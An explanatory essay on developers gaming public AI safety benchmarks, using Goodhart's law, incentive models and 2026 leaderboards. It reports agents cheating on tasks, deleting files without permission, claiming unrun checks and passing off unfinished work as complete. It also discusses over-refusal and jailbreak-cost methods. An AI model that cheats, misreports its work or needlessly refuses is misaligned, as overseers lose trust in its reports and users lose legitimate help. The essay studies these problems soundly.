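# Gaming of public model metrics, and what it means for judging AI developers by their models' safety scores

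## What public model metrics measure, and why they are read as signs of safety culture

A public metric is a published score or ranking that lets outsiders compare AI models. Customers use these metrics to choose a model, investors to judge which company is ahead, and journalists to write headlines. Most of these metrics measure ability, such as skill at mathematics or programming. A safety score is a public metric that measures how a model responds to harmful requests or attacks, how honest it is, or how well it stays within the limits of its authority.

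High scores on public safety tests are reasonable evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, as long as the developer pays no attention to who is judging it by those scores. A developer that knows it is judged this way has a reason to work on the score itself. Some developers have already done this with capability rankings. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on a popular leaderboard that differed from the version it released. Gaming a metric means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure by as much.

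### Benchmarks and rankings by vote

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Few people care whether a model can solve grade-school problems, so the score matters only if solving them well goes along with reasoning well, a condition researchers call construct validity.

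This condition is harder for safety benchmarks to meet because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. Researchers are also fairly lax about checking whether benchmarks meet it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

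Exact matching rarely works for safety tests because a difficult conversation has many acceptable replies. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios and uses another AI model as a judge to grade each conversation from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a user has a business plan whose economics do not work and responds to the model's criticism by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism rather than deferring to the claimed authority. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.84 with human raters' grades, although the judge and the humans often gave different reasons for the same verdict. Petrova and Burden publish the results as a leaderboard that ranks the models by score.

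Rankings from human votes work without an answer key. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site's operators convert the votes into ratings, using a formula in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and model A should win about 64% of its contests with model B if it leads by 100 points. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so developers have no fixed list to memorise. But the ranking measures what visitors like, which may be accuracy but may also be length, tidy formatting or flattery.

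### What a model's name refers to

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save its state along the way as checkpoints. From one checkpoint they can make several variants, which differ in later training, settings, or surrounding software such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Outside testers usually reach a model through an API endpoint, an internet address where a program sends a prompt and gets a reply. Testers see little besides the reply. The developer chooses which variant the endpoint uses and can switch to another.

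One model name can cover several versions with different scores, and this causes confusion even when nobody intends it. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3 Opus, which compared the model with GPT-4 using figures from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement. By 2024 OpenAI was offering newer versions, called GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both results. Chan thought Anthropic's choice was not unreasonable and the resulting error was small. But the result of the comparison depended on which version of GPT-4 was used.

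The usual source for details of what a developer tested is the system card, a document that the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, limitations and test results. Outside graders rely heavily on such documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, acknowledges that its graders cannot verify individual company claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

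### Safety culture and the search for an outcome

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, trace it to the international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which concluded that formal procedures needed a culture to support them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals".

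The competing goals matter in that definition because almost any company will choose the safer option when it adds no expense or delay. Safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when the safer option costs money or delays a launch. Written rules are a poor guide to safety culture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear facilities to tighten their security, but security officers at one plant were later found sleeping in a "ready room" while on shift.

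Researchers mostly measure safety culture by surveying staff, who rate themselves generously. Morrow and colleagues analysed answers from 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear sites. On statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", the average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and those answers had little relation to how the plants performed. To find out whether an indicator of culture means anything, researchers need to compare it with an outcome criterion, such as an injury rate.

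Reactor accidents are too rare to compare with survey scores, so Morrow and colleagues used smaller, more frequent events. Sites with higher overall survey scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the following year (−0.27). The scores therefore account for about 14% and 7% of the variation between sites. The rate of workplace accidents had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. In shipping, *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?* tested whether crews' answers predicted their vessels' safety outcomes in the following year and found that they did not. Even industries with long records find only a modest link between measured culture and outcomes, and it depends a good deal on which outcome they choose.

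People who judge AI developers have less evidence, and many start from company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for having "a strong risk culture" because its safety framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The mention alone doesn't show that the company follows those practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors go beyond checking that policies exist and assess whether an organisation actively looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents. Most outsiders lack the access to do this.

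Outsiders also cannot count disasters to judge a developer's safety culture, because no AI system has caused an accident comparable to Chernobyl. Smaller harms do occur, and Petrova and Burden cite a database that recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024. But the Future of Life Institute finds many such harms hard to attribute, or to compare consistently across companies. A company with a hundred times as many users as another will also probably appear in more incident reports, whatever its culture.

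The safety of released models looks like a good substitute. Every developer in question releases models, and a tester can run the same scenarios on all those models. The results also vary enough to be useful, as Morrow and colleagues wanted their smaller events to do. Petrova and Burden found a statistically significant difference in 216 of the 276 possible pairs among their 24 models. The scores also cluster by developer, with Anthropic models in the top two places and Mistral models in the bottom three.

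The Future of Life Institute uses models' benchmark results to help grade AI companies. It counts these results among "demonstrated safety outcomes", as opposed to commitments or processes, but admits that its methods may undervalue safety culture. The grades get wide press coverage. Axios reported which companies had moved up and down in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered the previous edition. Other scoreboards have followed, including one for AI agents that Whitehead (2026) described in December in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

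Model scores agree rather well with the institute's judgments of the companies at the extremes, where both put Anthropic first and Mistral last, but less well in the middle. The institute ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Yet xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 3.72 on Petrova and Burden's scale, above all three of the Meta models they tested, the best of which scored 3.51. The two assessments were some months apart and covered different things, so this is not a clean test, but it is a reason not to treat a model's score and its developer's habits as the same thing.

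### From culture to score

The inference from a safety score to a safety culture depends on a chain of four items, joined by three links:

culture → safety work → the model's actual behaviour → the published score

Suppose a developer's leaders and staff put safety first even when it is expensive. They will hire more people for safety work, test for longer and hold back a model that is not ready. If this work succeeds, the model will behave better with real users, including on requests that nobody anticipated. A tester then samples this behaviour and publishes a score. Someone who infers the developer's safety culture from that score is reasoning backwards through these steps, and the inference is reliable only if every step holds.

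Inferring a developer's safety culture from its models' safety scores can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Conscientious people may do safety work that turns out to be ineffective. A model may also score better for reasons unrelated to safety work. Petrova and Burden cite research by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could rank higher just by building a more capable model. And a test may measure the wrong behaviour.

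These losses compound. Suppose each item in the chain correlates with the next at 0.7, which is generous, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between culture and score is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Even without gaming, differences in culture would account for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

Some safety researchers would object to this chain of inference. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, incentives, software and surroundings, whereas a benchmark result describes one component. They point to Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner differed in ways that Boeing had not told pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues accept that good component results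 are necessary. On their view, then, a bad safety score still counts somewhat against a developer, but a good one is considerably less reassuring.

Gaming raises a model's published score while leaving its behaviour in ordinary use more or less unchanged. The developer need not change its culture or do any more safety work, so a careless company that games the metric can end up with the same score as a careful company that does not. Psychologists call this kind of outside influence on an outcome criterion "criterion contamination". Gaming also requires little ingenuity. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have much clearer methods for doing it than anyone has for building meaningful benchmarks.

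One of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Mistral is to "improve weak safety benchmark performance." Mistral could do this by making its models safer, or by raising their benchmark scores without making them safer.

### Gaming, improvement and fraud

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. If a model declines 400 of the 500 harmful requests in a test, its refusal rate is 80%. The developer would like a higher refusal rate.

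The developer might study the 100 failures and notice that most of them present the harmful request as fiction. Its engineers then write thousands of new examples of such requests and train the model to recognize and refuse them. The refusal rate rises to 92%, and the model also refuses 91% of 500 new requests from an outside tester. This is an honest improvement, because the developer used the test to find a weakness and then fixed it.

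Alternatively, the developer might game the test by obtaining a leaked copy of the 500 requests and training the model to decline them. The published rate is then 98%, but the rate on fresh requests is 81%. Anyone who repeats the test will get the published score, but it no longer describes how the model treats requests outside the test.

A developer could also announce a score of 98% without running the test. That would be fraud, and repeating the test once would expose it. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare and specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. Misleading claims usually mislead in other ways. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, for example, it reported a score of 88.7% on a test of academic knowledge, having let the model reason step by step before answering. The competing models in the comparison had not had that help, and without it GPT-4o scored 87.2%.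 OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption and no figure was false, but the comparison made GPT-4o's lead look larger than it was.

The fresh requests in the imaginary case are a held-out test, meaning the developer never had the items and so could not use them to train or choose the model. The gap between the published score and the held-out score was 17 points with the leaked test and 1 point with the honest fix. This gap roughly measures how far the published score differs from the model's actual behaviour. Real cases will often fall in between, because training on a leaked test can also teach a model something general. The definition of gaming includes the words "to the same degree" to cover such cases.

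However, a gap can arise by accident, because a developer that gathers text from the whole internet can train on a test without knowing it. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes those items more likely to be in a model's training data already. Someone choosing between models should discount the inflated score either way, but someone judging the developer's culture would want to know whether the inflation was accidental.

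## Why a score tells less once a reputation depends on it

Safety scores become a worse guide to how models behave as more depends on them. An economist and a psychologist each described this pattern in the 1970s, and later economists worked out how much information a measure loses as the rewards for scoring well increase.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy, but those relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart expected some trouble after the oil shock of 1973, but noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on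 it "for control purposes". Goodhart's account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line.

Later evidence supported the law. According to *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, a comparison of several developed economies found that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. Most people now know the law in a blunter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

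The American psychologist Donald Campbell had similar worries about social statistics. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a 1976 paper reprinted in 2011, Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." So the number becomes less accurate, and the activity it measures may get worse too.

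Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, shows both kinds of damage. Departments under pressure to raise the rate could distort the statistic by not recording complaints they had not solved. They could also damage the justice system by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglar probably had not committed.

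Another of Campbell's cases closely resembles training a model on a leaked test. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on how much the pupils' test scores rose, and they gave the pupils the answers to items on the test. The contractors argued in their defense that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test.

Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote offers a useful comparison. Chicago took elaborate precautions against election fraud and few against false census returns, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs and money depended on the votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

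An AI developer could cause Campbell's second kind of damage by training a model to refuse any request that resembles a harmful one in a public test. The model might then refuse to tell a worried parent which household chemicals are poisonous. This over-refusal makes the model less useful and the score less accurate.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

A measure can fail even when nobody tries to corrupt it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

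**Regressional** failure comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose a customer compares fifty models on a safety test and picks the top scorer. That model is probably safer than average, but it was probably also lucky with the questions. If the variance from luck is a quarter of the variance in true safety, the customer should expect only 80% of the winner's lead over the average to be real. A developer that tests several variants and publishes the best result deliberately exploits the same effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of failure to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

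**Extremal** failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where it used to work. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate on harmful requests probably goes with better recognition of harm. But a model that declines every request has a refusal rate of 100% without recognising harm at all. This failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in the ordinary range.

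**Causal** failure occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be longer. Training a language model with this reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

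In **adversarial** failure, someone with different goals acts on the measure, knowing that others will rely on it. Meta's separate leaderboard version of Llama 4 is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider adversarial failure the kind closest to Campbell's law. A capable enough model could also manipulate a measure without its developer's help. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* ruled this out for its own experiments because the models were too weak, but models have become far more capable since.

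The four often occur together. Gaming a public safety score is adversarial by definition, but a developer may well do it through one of the other three.

### Work that no test measures

A safety score covers only part of what a developer does for safety, and rewarding that part may harm the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

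In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between two tasks and the employer can measure the results of only one. A bonus for the measured task draws out more work on it, but also draws attention away from the other. The best size of bonus is proportional to

B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If unmeasured work is worth twice as much as measured work, and each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus is zero.

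Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when a job is worthless unless the worker does some of the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not much mind how they divide it between tasks. Even the smallest bonus for the measured task would then lead the worker to spend every hour on it, and the employer would get nothing of value.

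For an AI developer, the measured task might be training a model to decline the kinds of requests that appear in public tests. The unmeasured tasks include looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, protecting the model from theft, and delaying a launch when something looks wrong. Nobody can put a developer on a fixed wage, because thousands of customers, investors and journalists each decide how much a safety score matters.

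However, the two kinds of work can help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, d is negative and the best bonus is larger under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. The same may be true of AI safety. A developer that builds a system for generating thousands of harmful requests, in order to do well on public tests, can also use it to look for failures that no public test covers. Public scores will do less harm to unmeasured work, and may even help it, if developers can reuse much of what they build for the tests.

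### A model of score, stake and gaming ability

Developers differ in how safe their models are and in how readily they game a score, and someone who sees only the score cannot separate the two. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this situation. Each person in the model has a natural action, which is what they would do if they had nothing to gain by impressing anyone, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the visible result above that level. In Frankel and Kartik's slides (2020), gaming ability includes skill at manipulation, the private benefit of a better result, and willingness to cheat.

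A simplified version works for AI developers. Call a developer's true safety q and its gaming ability g. The developer adds x points to its score by gaming. Each point is worth s to its reputation, so s is the stake. Gaming costs x²/(2g), which means that each further point costs more than the last and that a developer with high g pays less. The developer chooses x to maximise

s·x − x²/(2g)

One more point of gaming brings in s and costs x/g. The developer stops when the two are equal, at x = s·g, so its published score is q + s·g.

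An imaginary developer called Careful has a true safety of 1 and a gaming ability of 2, while another called Slick has a true safety of 0 and a gaming ability of 4. With no stake, Careful leads 1 to 0. At a stake of 0.5, both score 2. At a stake of 1, Slick leads 4 to 3, although neither developer's model has become more or less safe.

The same thing happens across an industry. Suppose that true safety and gaming ability are unrelated and that each has a variance (a measure of how widely values are spread) of 1. The variance of the scores is then 1 + s², of which true safety contributes 1, so the share of score variance that reflects true safety is 1/(1 + s²).

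| Stake (s) | Share of score variance that reflects true safety | Chance that the higher scorer of two developers is really safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |

The last column also assumes that both qualities follow a bell curve. Its percentages stay above the 50% that a coin toss would get, so the score never becomes useless in this version of the model. But at a stake of 2, gaming ability accounts for four fifths of the differences between developers' scores, so a table of safety scores mostly shows who games best. Nobody appears to have measured the stake for any real safety score, so the percentages show how the loss grows with the stake, not how large it is today.

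Frankel and Kartik conclude that when more people start watching a result, the stakes rise and the result can become less informative for those who were already watching. For example, a researcher who has used a benchmark for years may learn less from it once investors start using it too.

The simplified model assumes that readers take scores at face value. In Frankel and Kartik's version, readers know about gaming and discount the scores, which makes gaming less worthwhile. Suppose the stake is 2 and readers count each point of score as half a point of safety. Developers then game as if the stake were 1, and true safety accounts for 50% of the variance in scores instead of 20%. Half a point is also the right amount to count given how much gaming remains, so neither readers nor developers have a reason to change.

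*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that readers could do better still by being more sceptical than the data seem to justify. In the same example, the best rule is to count each point as about 0.42. Gaming falls again and the share rises to about 59%. But each point would then be worth 0.59, so every reader would be tempted to give scores more weight than the rule allows. A single powerful reader, such as a search engine ranking websites, might be able to stick to the rule, but thousands of customers choosing AI models separately probably could not.

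### When gaming leaves the ranking intact

Gaming distorts comparisons in this model only because developers differ in gaming ability. If all of them had the same g, gaming would add the same number of points to each score and leave the ranking unchanged. The scores would still be too high, which matters to a customer who requires a minimum score or wants to know whether models are safer than last year. The ranking would also stay the same only if scores had room to rise. On a test with a maximum of 100%, developers that all game heavily will have scores bunched just below the maximum.

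Scores can also stay informative if the safer developers are better at gaming. If the correlation between true safety and gaming ability is 0.5, true safety accounts for 75% of the variation in scores at a stake of 1 and 57% at a stake of 2, compared with 50% and 20% if the correlation is zero. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that manipulation can improve a prediction if ease of manipulation is correlated with the outcome being predicted.

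Brazil's national school exam provides some evidence of this. Universities adopted the exam for admissions at different times, so similar students took it either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) compares the two groups. When the stakes were high, the score gap between rich and poor students widened, as one would expect if wealthy families paid for preparation. Yet the scores also became more informative about how students later did at university. Whatever helped students prepare for the exam may also have helped them with their degrees.

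It is doubtful that this carries over to AI. A large developer with many safety researchers probably knows more about how safety tests work, and could game them well if it wanted to. But gaming ability includes willingness to cheat, and a company that is scrupulous about safety may be scrupulous about its scores too. The correlation between safety and gaming ability would then be negative. At a correlation of −0.5, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true safety falls to 25% at a stake of 1 and to nothing at a stake of 2. At stakes above 2, developers with higher scores would on average be less safe.

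The highest scores in a ranking deserve extra suspicion if a few developers game the metric far more than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares different distributions of the gap between a measure and its goal. Optimising the measure does little harm if the gap follows a bell curve, but if very large gaps are common enough, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. With only a dozen or so major developers, it would be hard to tell from the scores alone which case applies.

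### When public scores make models safer

In the model so far, every point a developer adds to its score is fake. Supporters of public scoreboards would object that publicity also makes developers fix real problems. A company that comes last in a published table may well hire more safety staff, and its models may become safer as a result.

Schools provide some evidence for this. *Information, Market Incentives, and Student Performance* (2014) used a cut-off that determined which Brazilian schools had their exam results published. Publication raised average scores in private schools but not in public ones. It did not change which students attended, so the private schools had not raised their averages by recruiting stronger pupils. Schools competing for fees may have responded to publicity by teaching better, but the outcome was a score on the same exam, which narrow coaching can also raise.

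Another variable, λ (lambda), represents the fraction of each added point that reflects real improvement. The published score is still q + s·g, but the AI model's true safety is now q + λ·s·g. When λ is 0, the developer is only gaming the score, and when λ is 1, every added point is real.

The imaginary developer with a 500-request test shows how to estimate λ. Training on the leaked test raised the published refusal rate from 80% to 98%. Assuming the model would originally have declined 80% of fresh requests too, its refusal rate on those rose by only 1 point, to 81%. Only 1 of the 18 published points was a real improvement, so λ was about 0.06. The honest fix raised the published rate by 12 points and the fresh rate by 11, so λ was about 0.92.

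A score is much more informative when even part of the effort to raise it makes the model safer. At a stake of 2, true safety accounts for 20% of the variation in scores if λ is 0, about 30% if it is 0.06, and 90% if it is 0.5. The average model also becomes safer whenever λ is above zero. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise giving a measure more weight when the effort to raise it is productive.

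However, developers partly choose λ themselves. A point of score earns the same reputation whether it comes from gaming or from real improvement, so a developer that cares only about reputation will use whichever method is cheaper. A fuller model would therefore give gaming and improvement separate costs. It would also have both draw on the same engineers' time, as the two tasks draw on the same agent's attention in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If an engineer can add more points in a week by gaming than by improving the AI model, raising the stake may improve safety very little.

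Real improvement also does not help everyone who reads the scores. A customer wants to know how safely a model behaves now, and need not care whether publicity was the reason. But someone judging a developer's culture wants to know something closer to q, how safe its models would be if nobody were scoring them. For that purpose, the informative share is still 1/(1 + s²), however much of the improvement is real.

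## The public safety scores of 2026 and how each is produced

Between July and December 2026, four organisations published five safety scoreboards for AI models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades the companies themselves. The scoreboards differ in where their test items come from, how they judge whether an answer is safe, and whether they test the bare model or the full service with the developer's filters around it. These choices affect both the rankings and how easily a developer could influence them.

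### Scores for resisting attack

A developer usually protects a model with several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and may monitor its reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking, launched in July, based on how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. FAR.AI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley that accepts donations.

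Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other things. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The published score is what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

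Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain and $24 in the cyber domain alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok.

The $58 is an estimated cost, but the $14,000 is only a lower limit. Suppose, for illustration, that building and trying one attack costs $2. If 1 attack in 30 is a universal jailbreak, an attacker can expect to spend $60 finding one. If testers try 21,000 attacks and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 7,000 works, which puts the expected cost above $14,000. Any such limit depends on how long the testers searched as well as on how good the safeguards are, and it cannot be used to tell which of the two leading models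 is harder to break.

FAR.AI held back some attacks, and its headline figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a good result does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI thinks a bad result is more informative, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A bad result is therefore closer to evidence about a developer's priorities than most scores are, since the developer could have copied those defences but did not.

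The security company Gray Swan covers far more models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December, although few models have results on every benchmark. Its researchers write the test items and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. Many of the attacks come from public contests, where people compete for prizes by trying to break models whose names are hidden. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in this work, since *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers its evaluations to the kind of company the tracker rates.

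The tracker's scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon. An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 95% chance of getting past Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers can close attackers' accounts, so the real figures would differ.

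In the latest contest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break about two dozen models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the contestants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. A contest score therefore depends a good deal on which skilled people take part and which models they get to attack.

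Gray Swan also tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. One benchmark gives agents 25 ordinary scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat instead of doing the task, a form of reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Because Google released the last two under the same family name, a cheating rate for "Gemini 4" could refer to either model.

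### A score that also counts over-refusal

A model can do very well on the attack tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that is meant to prevent this. The company, which compares AI models for people choosing between them, combined its versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with one of its own. The new test checks whether a model still refuses when someone uses common techniques to get around its refusals.

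For each type of harm, the index includes harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The score combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests, R, with the rate of compliance on the harmless ones, C, and gives more weight to refusals. If the combination is an ordinary weighted average, it has the form

score = w·R + (1 − w)·C, with w greater than ½

Suppose w is two thirds. A strict model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90. A more relaxed model with rates of 85% and 94% scores 88, and a model that refuses everything scores 67. Refusing everything no longer gives the best score, but some overcaution can still raise it. With these weights, making a model stricter raises its score as long as each extra percentage point of harmful requests refused reduces the share of harmless requests answered by less than two points.

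The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. That makes the grades harder to dispute, but it also means a developer can score well without its model handling any difficult cases. Industry partners helped to identify the harms of most concern, and two of them, Nvidia and Microsoft, which also build models, helped to write the underlying list of risks.

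Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints, so any filter a developer runs there can contribute to the score. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters. Suppose two developers train models that each refuse 80% of harmful requests. One releases its model's weights, and the other offers its model only through an endpoint where a filter blocks half of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The first developer gets a refusal rate of 80% and the second gets 90%.

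This comparison is fair as a measure of what a determined person could get from each model, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. It is less fair as a measure of how well the two developers trained their models. The developer of the open model may have built an equally good filter and recommended it to every user, but the score would not count it. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking of open-weight models, which avoids part of the problem. It also plots safety against general ability, so readers can see whether the most capable models get the highest safety scores.

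### Scores from agents at work

On 8 October Arena, which ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of agents doing real work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. But even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

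The sessions come from people who bring their own tasks to Arena's Agent Mode, most often writing code. When Arena launched its general ranking of agents in June, it explained that the site picks the model for each session at random. This matters because people who choose their own model differ in what they ask for. If cautious programmers preferred one model and hurried ones another, the first model would look safer than it is. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks, so Arena can estimate a model's effect as

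effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

For example, if agents delete files without permission in 2% of one model's sessions and 3% of sessions overall, that model's effect is a reduction of 1 percentage point. Arena described this method for the general ranking, which uses signals such as users' approval and how quickly an agent recovers from errors. Arena also noticed behaviour there that is relevant to honesty, such as agents occasionally presenting partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

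The Alignment Index draws on 90,000 sessions across 27 models, an average of about 3,300 per model. A failure that happens once in 100 sessions would appear about 33 times for each model, which is enough to tell a careful model from a careless one. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear at all for most models. People who come to get work done also rarely ask for anything dangerous. The index is therefore better evidence about everyday carelessness than about rare and serious failures.

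Arena's agent safety ranking, published on 3 December, is based entirely on dangerous requests. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Arena built it. Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to pick 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, about 55,000 runs in all. The agents worked in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from real accounts, and other AI models judged whether each run had actually helped with the request.

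On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. The models complied more often with requests for help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

The rates were higher when Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of its five runs, 凤凰网 reported. The average rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash reached 68.3%, though nobody pressed the model to comply after it refused. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success in each run, M3.1 Flash would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. The lower figure means that it fairly consistently complied with some requests and refused others. A developer could look for what the requests it complied with have in common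 and fix that weakness.

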